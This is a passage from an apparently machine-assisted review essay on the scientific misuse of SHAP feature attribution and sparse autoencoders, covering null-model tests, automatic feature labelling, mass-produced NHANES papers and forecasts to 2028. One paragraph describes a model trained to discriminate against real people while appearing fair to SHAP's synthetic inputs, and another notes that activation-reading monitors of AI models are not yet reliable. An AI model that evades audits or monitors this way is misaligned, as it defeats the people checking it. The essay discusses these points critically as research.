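Items 3 and 4 would let a reader work out whether breakfast should get 41% or 31%. Items 8 and 9 are more valuable, because authors can't fill them in without running a test. The list isn't burdensome. Sarpong and Commey's made-up example for a credit model fits in one paragraph, including a warning that two of the features, income and debt-to-income ratio, are correlated.

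None of the ten checklist items, though, covers how well the model predicts or requires evidence from outside the model. The diabetes clinic could complete the whole checklist and still advise patients to eat more breakfast. Item 10 should prompt authors to mention the danger of causal misreading, but only if they recognize it. Sarpong and Commey call the checklist a proposal, and the ARRIVE trial suggests that it will change little if editors request a completed copy but never compare it with the paper.

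### The case for SHAP

A defender of SHAP could accept nearly all of this and blame the readers. The model in the diabetes example does use breakfast. It explains all of the variation in severity, while the best prediction from glucose alone would explain only half. Clark and colleagues, who do not defend SHAP, agree that the best possible model has to use suppressors when they exist. A score of zero for breakfast would hide the model's reliance on it from an engineer deciding which measurements the clinic could stop collecting.

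The same ranking can help researchers find errors even when it is worthless as biology. If creatinine dominates a model meant to give early warning of kidney disease, the researchers learn that the model is mostly reproducing the diagnosis, and they can rebuild it before anyone relies on it. Data leakage, in which information about the outcome gets into the inputs, sometimes shows up this way too. Finding these errors takes someone who knows which features to expect, but it doesn't require a causal diagram.

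I would not, however, grant that SHAP describes the model correctly in every sense.

 

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, construct a model with two yes-or-no features. If feature 1 is "yes", the output is always 1. If feature 1 is "no", the output is 1.5 when feature 2 is "yes" and −0.5 when it is "no". When both features are "yes", feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1, so changing feature 2 would make no difference. Yet feature 1 gets a SHAP score of 0 and feature 2 gets 0.25.

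The arithmetic is right. The average output is 0.75, and revealing feature 1 raises the prediction by 0.25 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if it comes second, so the two changes cancel out. SHAP measures how far each feature moved the prediction from the average, while Létoffé and colleagues want to know which features guarantee the prediction. Both questions are reasonable, but an auditor who assumes that a score of zero means the model ignored a feature will sometimes be wrong. An auditor also can't rely on SHAP if the developer is hostile. Sarpong and Commey describe how Slack and colleagues trained a model to discriminate against real people but not against the artificial ones that SHAP creates.

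Some researchers in adopting fields state these limits well. *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology* warns that SHAP's popularity should not be mistaken for "mechanistic or causal validity". In *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, Zeng, Yusufujiang and colleagues (2026) studied why stroke patients in Kashgar, China, reach the hospital late. They trained models on 1,377 patients at one hospital and tested them on 1,015 at another. Next to the results, they write that average SHAP values are "not probabilities, odds ratios, or causal effects".

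To check whether the model was worth explaining, they also compared it with ordinary logistic regression. At the second hospital, the model's AUC was 0.771, against 0.756 for regression, a difference that could easily be chance. They concluded that regression estimates and the observed risks in each group might be more useful to health officials than SHAP scores.

They were careful with SHAP, but their analysis has a problem elsewhere. The largest difference they report is that 85.5% of "non-ambulance" patients arrived late, compared with 49.3% of those who came by ambulance. But the hospital had not recorded how 924 of the 948 "non-ambulance" patients traveled.

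## Sparse autoencoders and probes in biology and other sciences

SHAP can only measure the importance of inputs that researchers chose to give a model. But a model trained on millions of protein sequences may have learned patterns that no biologist knows about. Researchers look for these patterns in the model's activations, using probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE produces thousands of candidate patterns, and most of the work is finding out which ones are meaningful.

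### How an SAE learns its features

ESM-2 is a protein language model. Its developers trained it to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. For each amino acid in a sequence, every layer of the model produces a list of activations, $x$, which has 320 numbers in the smallest version. An SAE converts $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths, $z$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

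$$z = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and $z_j$ is the amount of feature $j$ in the mixture. Training adjusts the weights to minimize this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Suppose an activation is (3, 4). With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the SAE uses two features, with strengths 3 and 4, and the penalty is 7λ. With the direction (0.6, 0.8), a single feature of strength 5 reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of only 5λ, so training moves toward that direction. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest features.

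A sparse autoencoder's loss rewards reconstructing a model's activations from a small number of active features. It has no term for biological meaning, so researchers have to check separately whether the features are meaningful.

### From features to hypotheses

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, worked out a discovery procedure for ESM-2 that other researchers have since reused:

1. Run five million protein sequences through the model and save the activations from each layer.
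2. Train an SAE with 10,240 features on each layer.
3. For each feature, find the proteins and positions where it is most active.
4. Compare those positions with Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed annotations such as binding sites and domains (parts of a protein with their own structure or function).
5. Ask a language model to describe the features, including those that match nothing in the database.
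6. Look for proteins where a feature is active but the expected annotation is missing, and propose adding it.

In step 4, they counted a match only if it held up in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. The second set matters because 10,240 features, 433 annotations and five activation thresholds make about 22 million combinations per layer, and some will match by chance.

Up to 2,548 features per layer matched an annotation, compared with at most 46 of the model's individual neurons. As a negative control, Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and repeated the analysis. No features matched a Swiss-Prot annotation, although hundreds responded to a particular amino acid. (They tried 20 SAEs per layer on the real model and only six on the shuffled one, but extra tuning can hardly explain a gap that large.)

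Step 6 produced some correct predictions. One feature marked a short pattern called a Nudix box, and it was strongly active in a protein with no Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, already listed a Nudix motif in that protein, so the method succeeded but did not discover anything new. A different feature suggested binding sites in proteins that had no such annotation, and Simon and Zou say that these would need further validation.

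### How researchers have validated applications

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, describe their aim as "studying the model to study the biology". They trained probes on SAE features from a protein model to predict properties such as how well a protein withstands heat and where in the cell it ends up. The probes identified sequence patterns that biologists already knew to matter, a useful positive control. For predictive features with no known function, they offer hypotheses about unknown mechanisms.

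Other teams have compared features with laboratory measurements. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make many altered versions of a protein and measure how well each works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* found that proteins lost more function when a mutation silenced a feature at more positions, although the SAE was trained without these measurements. *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (2025) used features to predict the performance of altered proteins from as few as 24 examples, and the predictions matched or beat those from ESM-2's ordinary activations.

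When a feature suggests a hypothesis, a new experiment designed to test it would be stronger evidence than agreement with existing measurements, because researchers can try many features and many ways of summarizing them until something fits the old data. In MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, one early interpretability study's lead author treats learning new biology from these models as a future prospect.

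Reusing the procedure can also introduce new problems. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* applied Simon and Zou's type of SAE to a model fine-tuned to predict the heat stability of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. The researchers warn that the resulting features are not independent of the fine-tuning. Any features that track heat stability may do so partly because the model was trained to predict it.

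At least one feature from a genome model has been tested independently. The paper introducing Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, reported a feature associated with prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested the feature on new genomes. In some, the feature was active in the right regions, but in others it was noisy or responded to something else. The feature was learned without any labeled prophages, yet it averaged 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, close to the 0.680 scored by a classifier based on the same model.

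HypotheSAEs, a 2025 method for social scientists, applies the same idea to text. It trains an SAE on numerical summaries of texts such as headlines, selects the features that best predict an outcome such as clicks, and uses a language model to describe each feature. It might produce the hypothesis that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. A researcher can test this on new headlines without using the SAE, so a poorly described feature would do limited harm.

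### An atlas of single-cell models

Geneformer and scGPT were each trained on measurements of gene activity in about 30 million individual cells. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of both models and cataloged 82,525 features in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT.

To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most strongly and tested whether they overlapped with known gene groups in five databases more than chance would predict. Between 29% and 59% of features had at least one match, depending on the model and layer. In Geneformer, features with any match averaged nearly eight, so naming a feature often means choosing among several matches.

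The atlas also includes a more demanding test. In an earlier experiment, researchers had suppressed genes one at a time in leukemia cells. Kendiukhov ran data from these cells through Geneformer to see which features changed. Suppressing a gene changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes tested. Forty-eight of the 100 genes code for transcription factors (proteins that turn other genes up or down) with known targets, but the changed features matched those targets for only three.

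The SAE may have been trained on too few cell types, so Kendiukhov trained another on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells. The count rose from three to five, but the five included none of the original three, so the increase looks more like chance than progress.

An SAE feature can match a database even if the model hasn't learned the underlying causal relationship. Suppose gene A turns on genes B and C. B and C will tend to be active in the same cells, and a model can predict gene activity well just by learning that they are active together. An SAE may find a feature for B and C, and a database may correctly list them in the same pathway. But the model need not represent that A controls them, so it may be unable to predict the effect of suppressing A. The partial correlations in symptom networks had the same limitation.

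Intervening on the model doesn't solve this problem. Kendiukhov removed 50 Geneformer features one at a time. The model's predictions typically changed 2.36 times as much for genes that fit the feature's label as for other genes. This is evidence that Geneformer uses the features, but not that cells work the same way. (In scGPT there was no such difference, but that test used placeholder values for gene activity, so it says little.)

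Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer itself lacks regulatory knowledge. A companion study of the two models' attention weights, which control how information moves between genes, suggests the same. But the second SAE rules out only one alternative explanation. The database of known targets covers only a fraction of the real ones. On average, only 2.5 features responded to each suppressed gene, which left few chances for a match. The SAE may also have missed features that the model contains.

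### When SAEs miss real features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a positive control to measure how many features SAEs miss. The test activations were built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, with about 20 active at a time. Three of the four SAE designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. TopK, the design Kendiukhov used, recovered 43%.

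The SAEs mostly recovered the common features and missed the rare ones. If the same happens in biology, they will tend to recover familiar protein families and miss unusual mechanisms, which are more likely to be new to science. But the result depends heavily on the artificial data. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none.

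### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. The mildest restriction let each feature's direction move only a limited distance from where it started. These SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones on several standard measures. They scored about 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On a test of whether changing features could edit a fact without disturbing related facts, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

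The features were less random than this makes them sound, because they still had plenty of room to learn. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means identical and 0 means at right angles). Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

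Stricter versions did worse. SAEs with directions completely fixed at random accounted for 43 to 57% of the variation in one layer, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs, and their score for editing facts fell to about 0.56. But on a test of whether a single feature could identify a concept, such as the topic of a news story, they scored 0.69, close to the 0.72 for ordinary SAEs and well above the 0.50 for guessing. This is largely a multiple comparisons problem. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

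Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A separate language model described each feature and then used the description to predict which words would activate it. For the larger models, these predictions were about as accurate with random weights as with trained ones.

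Random networks can have interpretable features because text itself has structure. A random network still responds similarly each time it processes the same word, so an SAE can find a feature for that word, and a description such as "the word *watermelon*" is easy to confirm. Features in the trained models' later layers covered a wider range of words, but those in the random models' later layers did not. The interpretability score doesn't measure this difference.

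Simon and Zou's shuffled protein model behaved much the same way, with amino acids in place of words. *RumiFold* (2026), which presents a language model that predicts protein structures, instead used an untrained SAE as its null model. It compared the trained and untrained SAEs by counting how many features received a label from Swiss-Prot annotations.

| Study | What was random | Measure | Random version | Trained version |
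|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | The protein model | Features per layer matching Swiss-Prot | 0 | Up to 2,548 |
| *RumiFold* | The SAE | Features with a database label | 1.1% | 13.7% |
| Heap and colleagues | The language model | Interpretability score | Similar to trained in larger models | Similar to random in larger models |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Part of the SAE, in its mildest form | Interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |

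Comparisons with a database clearly distinguished trained networks from random ones, but scores from a language model did not. The type of data may also matter, since the first two rows concern proteins and the last two concern text. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess-playing models that used SAEs and found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

These tests don't show that biologists' features are meaningless, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. But a paper that supports its features only with an interpretability score or a good reconstruction hasn't ruled out that a random network or a partly random SAE would do as well. A match with complex annotations is better evidence if the paper also reports the match rate for a random version. Even then, it shows only that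 the trained model learned something related to the annotations.

### Errors in automatic labels

Biologists can't read tens of thousands of features by hand, so they increasingly use language models to describe them. Biohub released SAEs for ESMC, its protein model. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 agents wrote biological descriptions for all 16,384 features of one of them. *RumiFold*'s SAEs are the same size, but a database rule labeled only 13.7% of the features in one of them. The models differ, and the same rule labeled more features in ESMC's activations than in *RumiFold*'s. But a language model asked for a description will nearly always supply one, even for a feature that a database rule would leave blank.

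Simon and Zou tested their automatic feature descriptions by having a language model use them to predict how strongly each feature would respond to new proteins. The typical correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.72. But they also gave the model database information about each protein, and it predicted only the feature's peak strength, not where in the protein the peak would occur. A description could therefore score well if it identified the right protein family but was wrong about which part of the protein the feature responded to.

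Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what a language model recognizes when it judges a feature from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. They showed Claude five stretches of protein, four of which activated a feature, and asked it to find the odd one out. Claude was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids was right 36% of the time. Of the 17 features that passed the test with Claude, 16 also passed with the rule. Much of Claude's apparent biological judgment may therefore have been recognition of a repeated amino acid.

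Jedryszek and Crook used features known to mark a single amino acid as a positive control. In an early version of the experiment, Claude could write only a very short answer, and it scored 17% on these features. With more room to answer, it scored 97%. Without this control, they might have concluded that the features they were testing had no clear meaning.

They then tested each description as a prediction. For example, if a feature supposedly marks amino acids that hold zinc in place, it should be active at known zinc-binding sites more often than at the same amino acids elsewhere. All 17 claims about which amino acid a feature marked were correct, which is unsurprising because Claude had seen the highlighted letters. Claims about the biological setting held up in 11 of the 16 cases they could test. Some of the other five may still be true, because a few of the tests had little statistical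 power.

A feature can have an accurate label and still miss many of the cases that the label describes. One Boltz-1 feature marked the amino acid histidine in a particular three-part motif. It was 114 times as common there as among histidines in general, but it was active in only 9 of the 23 copies of the motif. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested for this problem in text by generating new passages similar to those that had activated each feature. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half of the new passages or fewer. Human judges confirmed that the passages that failed to activate a feature usually resembled the originals.

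A biologist shouldn't treat an inactive "zinc-binding" feature as evidence that a protein doesn't bind zinc. A larger SAE may not help, because Tian and colleagues found that features in larger SAEs were less sensitive on average.

### SHAP applied to SAE features

Researchers with thousands of features usually want to know which matter most. One approach is to train a probe to predict something from the features and then use SHAP to see which features the probe relies on. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this approach on GPT-2, a small language model, using film reviews. They trained probes to tell positive from negative reviews and ranked the features with SHAP and other attribution methods. Then they changed 116 features inside GPT-2, one at a time, and measured how much each change made the model favor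 "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

For the more complex of the two probes, the rankings from SHAP and two similar methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. But SHAP's ranking correlated at only 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, and its scores did not reliably predict whether a feature would push GPT-2 toward the positive or the negative word. Agreement between the attribution methods was therefore poor evidence that any of them was accurate for GPT-2.

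Part of this gap arises because SHAP explained the probe while the interventions tested GPT-2, and a probe can rely on features that GPT-2 barely uses. Biologists who rank SAE features this way face the same gap between the probe and the model, plus a second one between the model and the cell.

### The case for using SAEs to generate hypotheses

Many of these problems matter less if researchers use SAEs only to suggest ideas. A wrong label then leads to one failed experiment, and nobody has to believe the label before testing it. SAEs also have a clearer advantage in this role, because they can propose patterns that nobody thought to label. If a biologist already has a concept and labeled examples, a classifier trained on those examples will often work better, as it did for prophages.

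The quality of the hypotheses matters even when a proper experiment follows. Suppose laboratories test SAE hypotheses with 80% power and the usual 5% significance threshold. By the formula used for genetic associations, about 80% of the significant results will be true if one in five hypotheses is correct, but only about 25% will be if one in 50 is. Candidate genes for depression were also plausible hypotheses, but most were not confirmed.

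To estimate the share of correct hypotheses, a laboratory would have to test a random sample of them, not just the most appealing ones. It would also need to compare them with hypotheses from a simpler method. Jedryszek and Crook found that a simple count of which amino acids activated a feature was better than a more elaborate method, which required training additional SAEs, at picking out features that would pass their test.

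Software already makes SAEs available to people who may not run such comparisons. *GENOME-FACTORY* (2026) presents a package that lets biologists train genome models and interpret them with an SAE without writing code. The paper describes the SAE tool as a first step, not "a fully validated tool for biological discovery".

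## Forecasting misuse from the historical record

Nobody can say yet whether published uses of SHAP and SAEs are getting better or worse, but older methods offer a rough guide. If a new method spreads under the same conditions as an older one that was misused, we should expect similar misuse, though this inference is weak because there are so few cases.

### Which past cases the new methods resemble

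The table scores each method as it was when it was spreading fastest. The first four conditions should make misuse more likely, and the next three should make it less likely. Ground truth is weak if researchers rarely learn whether a finding was right. A method is unsettled if experts in its source field still disagree about how it should work. The scores are judgments, and another reader would change some of them.

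| Method | Easy tools | Public data | Weak ground truth | Unsettled | Reviewers who know it | Cheap negative controls | Compulsory checks | Early record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Some | No | No | Poor, later better |
| Contagion regressions | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Few | Yes | No | Poor |
| Scale-free claims | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Some | Yes | No | Poor, later better |
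| Symptom networks | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Some | Partly | No | Mixed |
| Candidate genes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Some | No | No | Poor |
| Two-sample Mendelian randomization | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Few | Yes | No | Poor |
| Machine-learning prediction | Yes | Partly | No | No | Few | Yes | No | Poor |
| Genome-wide association | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Most | Yes | Yes | Good |
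| Crystallography | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Most | Yes | Yes | Good, with lapses |
| **Feature attribution** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Few | Yes | No | |
| **SAEs** | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Partly | No | |

Nearly all the methods had easy tools, so easy tools can't explain why some did better. Negative controls that took little effort were available for four of the seven methods without a good early record, but most researchers didn't run them, so their availability doesn't explain the difference either. Genome-wide association and crystallography are the only methods with compulsory checks, but they are also the only ones that most reviewers understood, so the table can't separate those two explanations. Claims about scale-free networks improved without either, probably because researchers lost little from a negative result.

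Feature attribution differs from two-sample Mendelian randomization in only one column of the table. Drug trials have tested some of the causes that Mendelian randomization proposed, but SHAP rankings rarely get a comparable test. SAEs are closest to symptom networks, another unsettled method whose specialists are quick to publish criticisms of it. But SAEs also share a problem with brain imaging that the table leaves out. Researchers can search tens of thousands of features in an SAE, as they can voxels in a scan, and they name a feature after whatever tends to activate it. If this problem matters more than the conditions in the table, SAEs could do worse than symptom networks did.

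Well-documented failures are overrepresented in the table, so seven poor or mixed records out of nine is not a failure rate.

### The precedent of data leakage

Machine learning spread through the sciences as a tool for prediction before researchers began interpreting their models. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews in which researchers had checked machine-learning papers in their own field. They found 22 reviews, from 17 fields, that reported data leakage in a total of 294 papers.

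Leakage makes a model look more accurate than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan sort it into eight types, some of them very simple. In one study, images of the same patients appeared in both the training and test data, although the claim was about new patients. Another study predicted high blood pressure from features that included whether a person took drugs for it. SHAP could describe such a model perfectly and rank drug use as the most important feature.

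The count of 294 papers is a lower bound, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code. It isn't a rate, and it doesn't show whether leakage was becoming more common. Kapoor and Narayanan were looking for reviews that documented errors, so the fact that all 22 found leakage is less striking than it sounds.

Their own study of civil war prediction is more informative. They found 12 papers that predicted civil wars, tested the predictions on separate data, and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and those four were the only ones that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. All four had appeared in leading political science journals. After the errors were corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers, and in the fourth their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

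This is a worrying precedent because the conditions were fairly good. Computer scientists had long agreed that a model needs a clean test set, and outcomes such as whether a war broke out are easy to check. Researchers in each field still had to rediscover the same mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form about leakage, but they concede that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, which is the weakness the ARRIVE trial exposed.

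### Thousands of papers from the same data

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) aims to interview and examine about 10,000 Americans in each two-year round, and anyone can download the results. The latest round has more than 700 variables, which form about 245,000 pairs. Even if no two variables were related, about 12,000 pairs would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. Mainous (2025), in *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*, suspects that some groups simply correlate the variables and look for pairs that pass.

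Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for papers that used NHANES to link a single factor to a disease. They found 341 published from 2014 to early October 2024. About four a year appeared through 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 by early October. Some researchers used only part of the data without explaining why. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, ten left out available years of data.

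Depression was the disease studied most often, with 28 papers linking it to factors ranging from cadmium to dental health. Only 13 of those links remained significant after Suchak and colleagues corrected for 28 tests. That figure depends heavily on their use of the strict Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction would have kept all 28, because every result was already significant before correction.

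The p-values are better evidence of a problem. Thirteen of the 28 (46%) lie between 0.02 and 0.05. If all the links were real and every study had 80% power, about 15% of the significant p-values should fall in that range, and if none were real, 60% should. Low power could account for some of the excess over 15%, but many of the links are probably false.

Many papers also repeat each other. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 411 NHANES papers that studied the same factor and outcome as another paper, with at most small changes to the years or ages covered. The number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. As a test, they had language models rewrite published papers into three new ones with altered numbers. Each took about two hours, and none matched any single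 source closely enough to trigger the usual warning from plagiarism software.

In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) looked beyond NHANES to 36 health datasets. They extrapolated each dataset's 2014 to 2022 publication trend and compared the projection with the actual count. For nine datasets, the 2025 count exceeded the projection's 95% interval. Papers using those nine rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, about 11,600 more than the trend predicted. Papers mentioning genomics, which they counted as a control, grew by a factor of only 1.4. Titles also became more alike. The share of papers on CDC WONDER, an American public health database, with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69%.

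These 11,600 extra papers are not all bad. Some datasets, such as UK Biobank, had released new data that could attract good research. Spick and colleagues did not review the papers individually, and they can't tell paper mills from individuals working with a chatbot.

### How publishers have responded

Suchak and colleagues adapted the form letter for rejecting Mendelian randomization papers so that reviewers could use it for NHANES papers. PLOS updated its policy on health databases in September 2025, and Frontiers announced the same month that it had "raised the bar". *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (Rudan, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets out that journal's own reporting rules. Maupin and colleagues warn that stricter publishers may have diverted these papers to other journals without reducing their number.

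Publishers acted on NHANES papers about three years after the surge began. This was quicker than the response to Mendelian randomization papers, which *PLOS One* began screening about six years after MR-Base appeared.

Spick and colleagues want data providers to control access and require researchers to register their analyses in advance. Registration would make it harder to search for significant pairs, but their figures give only limited support for restricting access. The number of papers on TriNetX, open only to licensed institutions, grew eightfold, while the number on the Cancer Genome Atlas, which software can query directly, fell by a fifth. A template that reliably produces publishable results may do more than open data to increase the number of papers. Restrictions would also hinder people who check other researchers' work, as Eklund's team did with public brain scans.

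### Whether these papers use SHAP

Nobody seems to have counted how many mass-produced health papers combine machine learning with SHAP. The large majority of the papers Suchak and colleagues found relied on odds ratios. Those Maupin and colleagues found mostly used logistic regression, followed by linear regression. So far, the known surge has mainly involved statistical methods much older than SHAP.

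But neither search was likely to find many SHAP papers. Suchak and colleagues excluded any study that analyzed several factors together, as SHAP studies normally do. Maupin and colleagues looked for titles that named a particular factor and outcome.

Critics of these papers object that depression has many causes and that researchers should study them together. This objection could encourage the use of SHAP, because an author whose single-factor paper keeps getting rejected can put 30 factors into a model and publish the SHAP ranking. The new paper takes little more work and appears to answer the objection, but the ranking still doesn't show what causes depression.

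Chatbots can help with every stage of such a paper. *Unified comparison of machine learning paradigms for blood transfusion prediction* (2026), a SHAP study of children having heart surgery, discloses that DeepSeek helped with the study design and methodology. *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer* (2026) used Claude to help debug its analysis code. Such help makes careless papers easier to produce, as well as careful ones. It isn't a sign of bad work, and the cancer study also tested its model's accuracy and calibration.

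### How a literature fills with false findings

Suppose researchers in some field test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 1 in 20 is true, with 80% power. They will detect 40 of the 50 true ones. The number of false findings depends on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | True findings | False findings | Share of findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| 20% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
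| 50% | 40 | 475 | 8% |

Researchers can raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 50% without fraud, because analyzing pure noise in 14 independent ways gives a 51% chance of at least one significant result. NHANES completed ten rounds between 1999 and 2018, so researchers can choose from 55 sets of consecutive rounds. These sets overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 55 independent tries, but researchers can also vary the age range, the sex of the participants and the variables they adjust for. Extra tries would also detect more true effects, but at a 50% false-positive rate, fewer than 10% of the findings would be true even with 100% power.

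A field can degrade even if its careful researchers change nothing. If two findings from the 50% procedure appear for every one from the 5% procedure, the share of true findings in the whole literature falls from 46% to about 20%.

SHAP rankings don't have a false-positive rate in this sense, because some feature always comes first. If a ranking carried no information about causes, its top ten features would be causes as often as ten features picked at random, which is 5% of the time in this example. A good ranking should do better, but few researchers measure how much better.

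### What interpretability researchers say about their tools

Some developers of these tools have lowered their ambitions. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the past year has moved toward work that could improve AI safety within 6 to 18 months. Producing a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's activations into text are more promising, and Anthropic already uses some as the basis for monitoring its models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

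Lindsey also gives positive reasons for the change, including the need to investigate why AI systems have misbehaved, so the change does not show that the methods have failed. A biologist who wants ideas for experiments can accept less reliability than a company that is trying to catch a dangerous model.

The tools are still changing quickly, however. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call SAEs a valuable tool, but they introduced yet another design in June. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), also in *Circuits Updates*, describe a repair to the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic had introduced earlier that year. The lens is a method for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. It averages over many positions in a text, and some positions were so noisy that they corrupted the average.

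When researchers find a fault in an interpretability method, Anthropic's researchers can switch to the new version at once, but a biology laboratory that built its analysis on the old one may not hear about the fault for years. In brain imaging, most users of the FSL software were still using a loose statistical threshold three years after experts recommended a stricter one.

### Why the past may be a poor guide

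Neural networks are much easier to check than brains or societies. A researcher can record every activation, change any weight and run the same input again. Eklund's team needed brain scans from hundreds of people to measure false positives, while anyone with a trained model can shuffle its weights in seconds and repeat the analysis. This could let interpretability mature faster than fMRI did.

Being able to intervene on a model only helps with claims about the model, and even then it isn't enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. Outsiders also need the model and the data, and researchers often don't share even their code.

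AI agents could also make checking faster. An agent that can write a paper in an afternoon can also rerun the analysis on shuffled labels in that time. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, careful laboratories fall behind partly because careful work takes longer, and agents could remove that delay.

The simulation also favors low effort because false positives count as publications, and agents would not remove this second source of pressure. If careful work took no extra time, every laboratory would run one study per time step. With power at 0.8 and only new hypotheses, a laboratory at the starting level of effort would then publish 0.125 papers per step, while one at the minimum level would publish 0.68, more than five times as many. An author with a publishable result still has little reason to ask an agent for a control that might overturn it.

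Journals have a better reason to ask for data and code because agents could go beyond the automatic checks used in genetics and crystallography. They could automate checks that used to take an expert several days, such as retraining a model on shuffled labels to see whether the feature ranking changes. If journals required the data and code and routinely ran such checks, feature attribution might develop more like crystallography than like Mendelian randomization.

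### Five forecasts

The following forecasts assume that the resemblance to past cases holds but that cheap checks weaken it somewhat. The confidence levels are rough judgments.

| Forecast | Indicator and date | Result that would refute it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP spreads through papers based on open health data | Share of NHANES abstracts in PubMed that mention SHAP, 2028 compared with 2025 | The share less than doubles | 75% |
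| Medical researchers rarely test SHAP results against a null model | 100 random PubMed papers from 2028 with SHAP in the abstract | At least 20 report such a test, for example with shuffled labels | 70% |
| Biologists who use SAEs test them more often | 50 random biology papers from 2028 that apply SAEs | The share with a null model is less than twice the share among the SHAP papers | 65% |
| Stricter rules move mass production to other datasets | The method of Spick and colleagues, applied to papers from 2027 | NHANES papers have not fallen below their 2025 level, or fewer than two new datasets exceed their trend | 55% |
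| A large publisher sets rules for feature rankings | Policies of PLOS, Frontiers, BMC and *Scientific Reports* on December 31, 2028 | None has a written rule on feature rankings from public health data | 60% |

The forecast about null models is based on the surveys of SHAP in medicine, which found almost no tests of this kind. This forecast would probably be the first to fail if agents change researchers' habits.

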